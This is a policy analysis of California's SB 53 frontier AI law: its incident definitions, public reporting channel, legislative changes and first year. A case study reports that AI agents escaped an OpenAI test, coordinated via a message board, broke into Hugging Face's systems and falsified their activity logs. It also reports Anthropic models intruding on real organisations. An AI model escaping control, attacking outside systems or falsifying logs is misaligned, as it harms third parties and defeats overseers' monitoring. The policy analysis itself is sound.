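Most of the public praise was for the report's general approach and barely addressed whether users should report harms. In the week of the draft's release, Anthropic welcomed its emphasis on transparency, particularly about how companies protect their models from theft and test them for national security risks. Anthropic also noted that no law required frontier AI companies to have a safety and security policy, and said that governments could improve transparency without impeding innovation. Its statement does not mention adverse events or user reports, so it is not evidence of Anthropic's view on either.

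Business groups that had worried about regulation were also positive. In *Newsom-Appointed Group Releases Draft Report on AI*, the Bay Area Council noted its support for the veto of SB 1047, applauded the governor's "measured and balanced approach" and warned against onerous rules. In *Statement from Ahmad Thomas, CEO of SVLG*, the head of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group thanked Newsom for convening the experts and called for industry and policymakers to work together.

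Some supporters of the vetoed bill also liked the draft. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told CalMatters (2025) that it "seems like progress to me". He had signed an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies which, according to CalMatters, called for an adverse event reporting system and whistleblower protection. That makes him the closest thing to a safety advocate on record in favour of reporting. But his remark was about the draft in general, and Bommasani and colleagues cite the letter only when discussing whistleblowers.

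The report won approval from both sides of the SB 1047 dispute more easily because it endorsed no bill and left the most contentious details open. A business group could expect a narrow list of reportable harms while a consumer group hoped for a broad one.

In *California's New AI Policy Report*, the law firm Fisher Phillips warned employers that they might soon have to report harms such as biased hiring decisions and data breaches, and advised them to keep detailed records of decisions made with AI. In the Working Group's example of a hybrid system, only developers must report, so an employer that used a hiring tool could choose whether to report. But Bommasani and colleagues also say that mandatory reporting may be appropriate wherever information is most critical, so a legislature could include employers. This would make sense for biased hiring, since employers have records that rejected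 applicants usually lack.

The final version attracted more praise in June. The law firm Jones Walker called it the most sophisticated attempt so far at evidence-based AI governance, but doubted whether anyone could verify the safety of systems that the report describes as capable of strategic deception. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition considered the report a positive step, according to the group's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative, in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, welcomed the attention to whistleblowers but thought the recommendations fell short of the best international practice.

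The harshest criticism concerned liability, companies' legal responsibility for the harm they cause. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* objected that the report did not seriously consider liability, and that its publication more than halfway through the 2025 legislative session had held up progress. The article compared Newsom's decision to commission a study with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The Working Group had used the conduct of those same industries to argue for more transparency.

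Some comments on the draft also addressed liability. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance would probably not make AI companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law also held them liable. The Transparency Coalition wanted product liability laws, and Greenlining wanted consumers to have a right to sue. Leaving out liability is a serious omission for someone harmed by an AI product, because filing a report may help protect other people but does not compensate the person who files it.

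## What California enacted and how it has been carried out

When the Working Group published its final report, Senator Scott Wiener already had a new bill before the legislature. The bill, SB 53, was then mainly about protecting whistleblowers and planning a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the report came out, he announced amendments that would also make the largest AI companies disclose more about their models. He said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the amendments drew on the Working Group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

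The legislature praised the Working Group's "sound principles" in the Act's opening findings and gave two reasons for collecting reports. The first, which the Working Group had also given, was that reporting lets government monitor the effects of AI after release. The second was that authorities need prompt warning of threats to public safety. The reporting rules mostly serve the second purpose.

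### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 does not use the term "adverse event". It covers a narrower category, the critical safety incident, which takes four forms in the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
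- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

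Few harms from everyday use come near these thresholds. A fraud that took $1,000 from each of 10,000 people would cause $10 million in losses, or 1% of the property threshold, and those losses might not count as a single incident.

### Who reports, and who reads the reports

Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue applies to other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, although CalMatters reported that the law only targets companies with that much revenue.

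The Act requires Cal OES to create a reporting channel for both developers and members of the public. It does not define "member of the public", and nothing in the reporting section limits the phrase to Californians or to people who use AI. In this respect the Act is broader than the Working Group's proposal, which referred to downstream users. A job applicant rejected by an employer's AI tool, or a company attacked by an AI system, could use the channel without ever having used the model.

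Members of the public can report only critical safety incidents, under the same definition that applies to developers. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Unlike a developer's lawyers, most members of the public would struggle to explain why an event qualifies, because three of the four kinds of incident depend on facts mainly visible from inside the company: whether someone tampered with the weights, whether the developer lost control of the model, or whether the model deceived the developer. The fourth kind, a catastrophe, would usually be in the news before anyone reported it.

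The law also provides that Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" reports from the public, so it could leave every public report unread without breaking the law. This spares the agency from having to read large numbers of irrelevant reports, but it also means there is no guarantee that anyone will read a useful one.

All incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to obtain them. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about only the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The annual report does not have to count reports from the public that nobody reviewed or that described less serious harms.

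### How the bill changed over the summer

The July version of the bill already gave the public a right to report and distinguished between reports that officials must review and those they may review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing. But reports would have gone to the Attorney General instead of Cal OES. The Attorney General already had to run a whistleblower hotline and refer calls to the right authority. At the July hearing, the committee proposed adding the 24-hour rule and having the Attorney General publish an annual summary. The final law requires Cal OES to send its summary to the legislature and the governor, but doesn't expressly require it to publish one.

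The definition of an incident changed more:

| Type of incident | July 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | Reportable whether or not anyone was hurt | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
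| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 made the law somewhat broader, but the other changes narrowed it. Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" matters most for reports from the public, because it makes it harder to add up many small losses with a common cause. Those are the harms for which an agency most needs reports from many people.

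In its September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the narrowing to the concerns of the bill's opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weakened after technology industry lobbying. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 was removed.

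Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. By September, Anthropic and several labour and civil society groups supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, whose head had thanked Newsom for the Working Group's draft, opposed it, as did the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. All these positions were on the whole bill, so they are little evidence of anyone's views on taking reports from the public.

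There was also little time to discuss the final wording. When the amended bill went back to the committee on 11 September, two witnesses on each side had two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### How the law differs from the recommendation

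The legislature followed the Working Group closely on who reports, requiring developers to report and allowing others to do so. It also set a deadline and a penalty, the two features Gailmard and colleagues had added to the scheme.

The legislature took the Working Group's advice to start with a narrow set of reportable events, but its category, the "critical safety incident", is much narrower than the Working Group's example of material harm. The Working Group also wanted the criteria reviewed frequently. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The Department can recommend changes to which companies the law covers, but the Act does not assign any agency to consider whether those companies should report more kinds of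 harm.

The Working Group wanted reports to go to agencies with authority and expertise in the field concerned. Under SB 53, all reports go to Cal OES, which mainly handles emergencies. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies" after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Having one office is simpler for the person reporting, but a medical regulator would learn of a relevant case only if Cal OES chose to forward it.

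The law provides even weaker feedback to industry. The Working Group had suggested sharing anonymised findings with other developers so that they could fix similar faults. The law does not name other developers as recipients, and an annual summary of aggregated information may be too late and too general to help them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes the related criticism that it is unclear what consequences any of these reports will have.

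The legislature acted on the Working Group's advice to avoid duplicate reporting. Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least equivalent. The federal rule need not require reports to California, so a developer could satisfy the law without reporting directly to Cal OES.

### A user harmed by medical advice

If a chatbot told someone to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine and the person ended up in hospital, this would be an adverse event under the Working Group's broader definition, though a narrow initial list of harms might have left it out.

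Under SB 53 it almost certainly would not qualify. Nobody tampered with the weights, and the model did not deceive its developer. The Act leaves "loss of control" undefined, but the phrase does not fit here because the model was under the developer's control when it gave the bad answer. Bad medical advice is also not one of the three kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk. The result would be the same if the person died or the same advice harmed 100 people. The mental health chatbot in Greenlining's example would fall outside the law for the same reasons.

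The injured person can also contact the developer, which must publish a way for people to reach it before or when it releases a new frontier model. But the law does not require the developer to record these complaints, count them or pass them to the state unless they reveal a critical safety incident. Information about this kind of harm stays with the developer, which is one of the problems the Working Group wanted to solve.

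### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The second case actually happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs, according to an investigation by the research non-profit METR.

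At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

Cal OES's conclusion is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident, since there is no suggestion of death, injury or damage on the scale of $1 billion. It is harder to understand for the fourth, because agents that falsify their logs are arguably deceiving their developer to defeat its monitoring. The exception for tests may not apply, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was about cybersecurity. The remaining condition is that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, both of which are on the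 law's list of dangerous conduct, but a break-in at one company falls far short of 50 casualties. Snow did not explain, in the remarks quoted, which condition was missing.

The July 2025 version of the bill had no such condition. Under that wording, the falsified logs alone would probably have made the incident reportable.

The Working Group's proposal doesn't fit this case neatly either, because it concerned harm from products in use. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the models involved included a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Hugging Face was harmed by that prototype but did not use it. SB 53 fits better on both points, because it covers internal use and lets any member of the public report. However, Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems, and it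 would have needed OpenAI's logs to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI.

Some victims may not know there is anything to report. At the same hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said the company had searched 141,000 of its own test logs after hearing about the OpenAI incident. It found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations, and it notified those organisations. Guru did not say whether any of them had already noticed, but the cases show why a public reporting channel cannot replace a duty on developers to look for incidents and report them.

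Mission Local's account does not mention anyone filing a report with Cal OES about Hugging Face. The reports are confidential, so someone could have filed one without the public finding out. The public learned what it knows from OpenAI and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave limited access.

### The law's first year

Cal OES has set up a secure portal, linked from its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports in confidence. The page refers readers to the full text of the bill instead of explaining what a critical safety incident is, which is a poor way to invite reports from people who are not lawyers.

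The page also gives no figures for reports received, from developers or from the public. The first annual report is due in 2027 and may not count the two separately. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Without published counts, an outsider cannot tell whether the channel receives few reports because few incidents qualify, because developers are not reporting them, or because hardly anyone knows it exists.

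The Hugging Face intrusion led to calls for a broader law, including from OpenAI, which said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, only the legislature can change the definition of a reportable incident.

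On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered two agencies, Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency, to recommend changes by 16 November. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom wanted advice on outside evaluators, emergency shutdown, and how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including intrusions like the recent ones. Legislators held their own review of SB 53 on 27 October, listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*. The next day, Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers had questioned company executives and experts at a committee hearing.

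On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the guide and the 2025 report, and Cuéllar, who co-led the Working Group, contributed to the guide. Singer and colleagues argue that California's early choices, including how to triage information about incidents, will shape how it manages risks for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. But their summary describes a system in which companies disclose evidence and government checks it, and it doesn't mention reports from the public.

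The guide discloses that three people changed jobs after working on it. Cuéllar joined Anthropic, one of the companies that SB 53 regulates. Michael Chen, another contributor, now works at Cal OES, and Dean Ball, an adviser, moved to OpenAI. Some of the people who wrote the guide also wrote the proposal it assesses, so its support for the general approach does not independently confirm that the approach works.

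Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Those frameworks might not accept reports from the public, since a legislature could copy SB 53's duty on developers without its public channel.

The state published its recommendations on 18 November. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing, power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. They would also "expand safety incident reporting", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, including Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of frontier technology. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027,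 promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Newsom's order was about what companies must report, but the change could affect the public too. Because SB 53 uses the same definition for everyone, adding loss-of-control incidents to it would let a company in Hugging Face's position report an intrusion without showing a catastrophic risk. Cal OES could still ignore the report unless the legislature also changed "may review" to "shall review". The patient who took the wrong dose would still have nothing to report, since no one had lost control of the chatbot.
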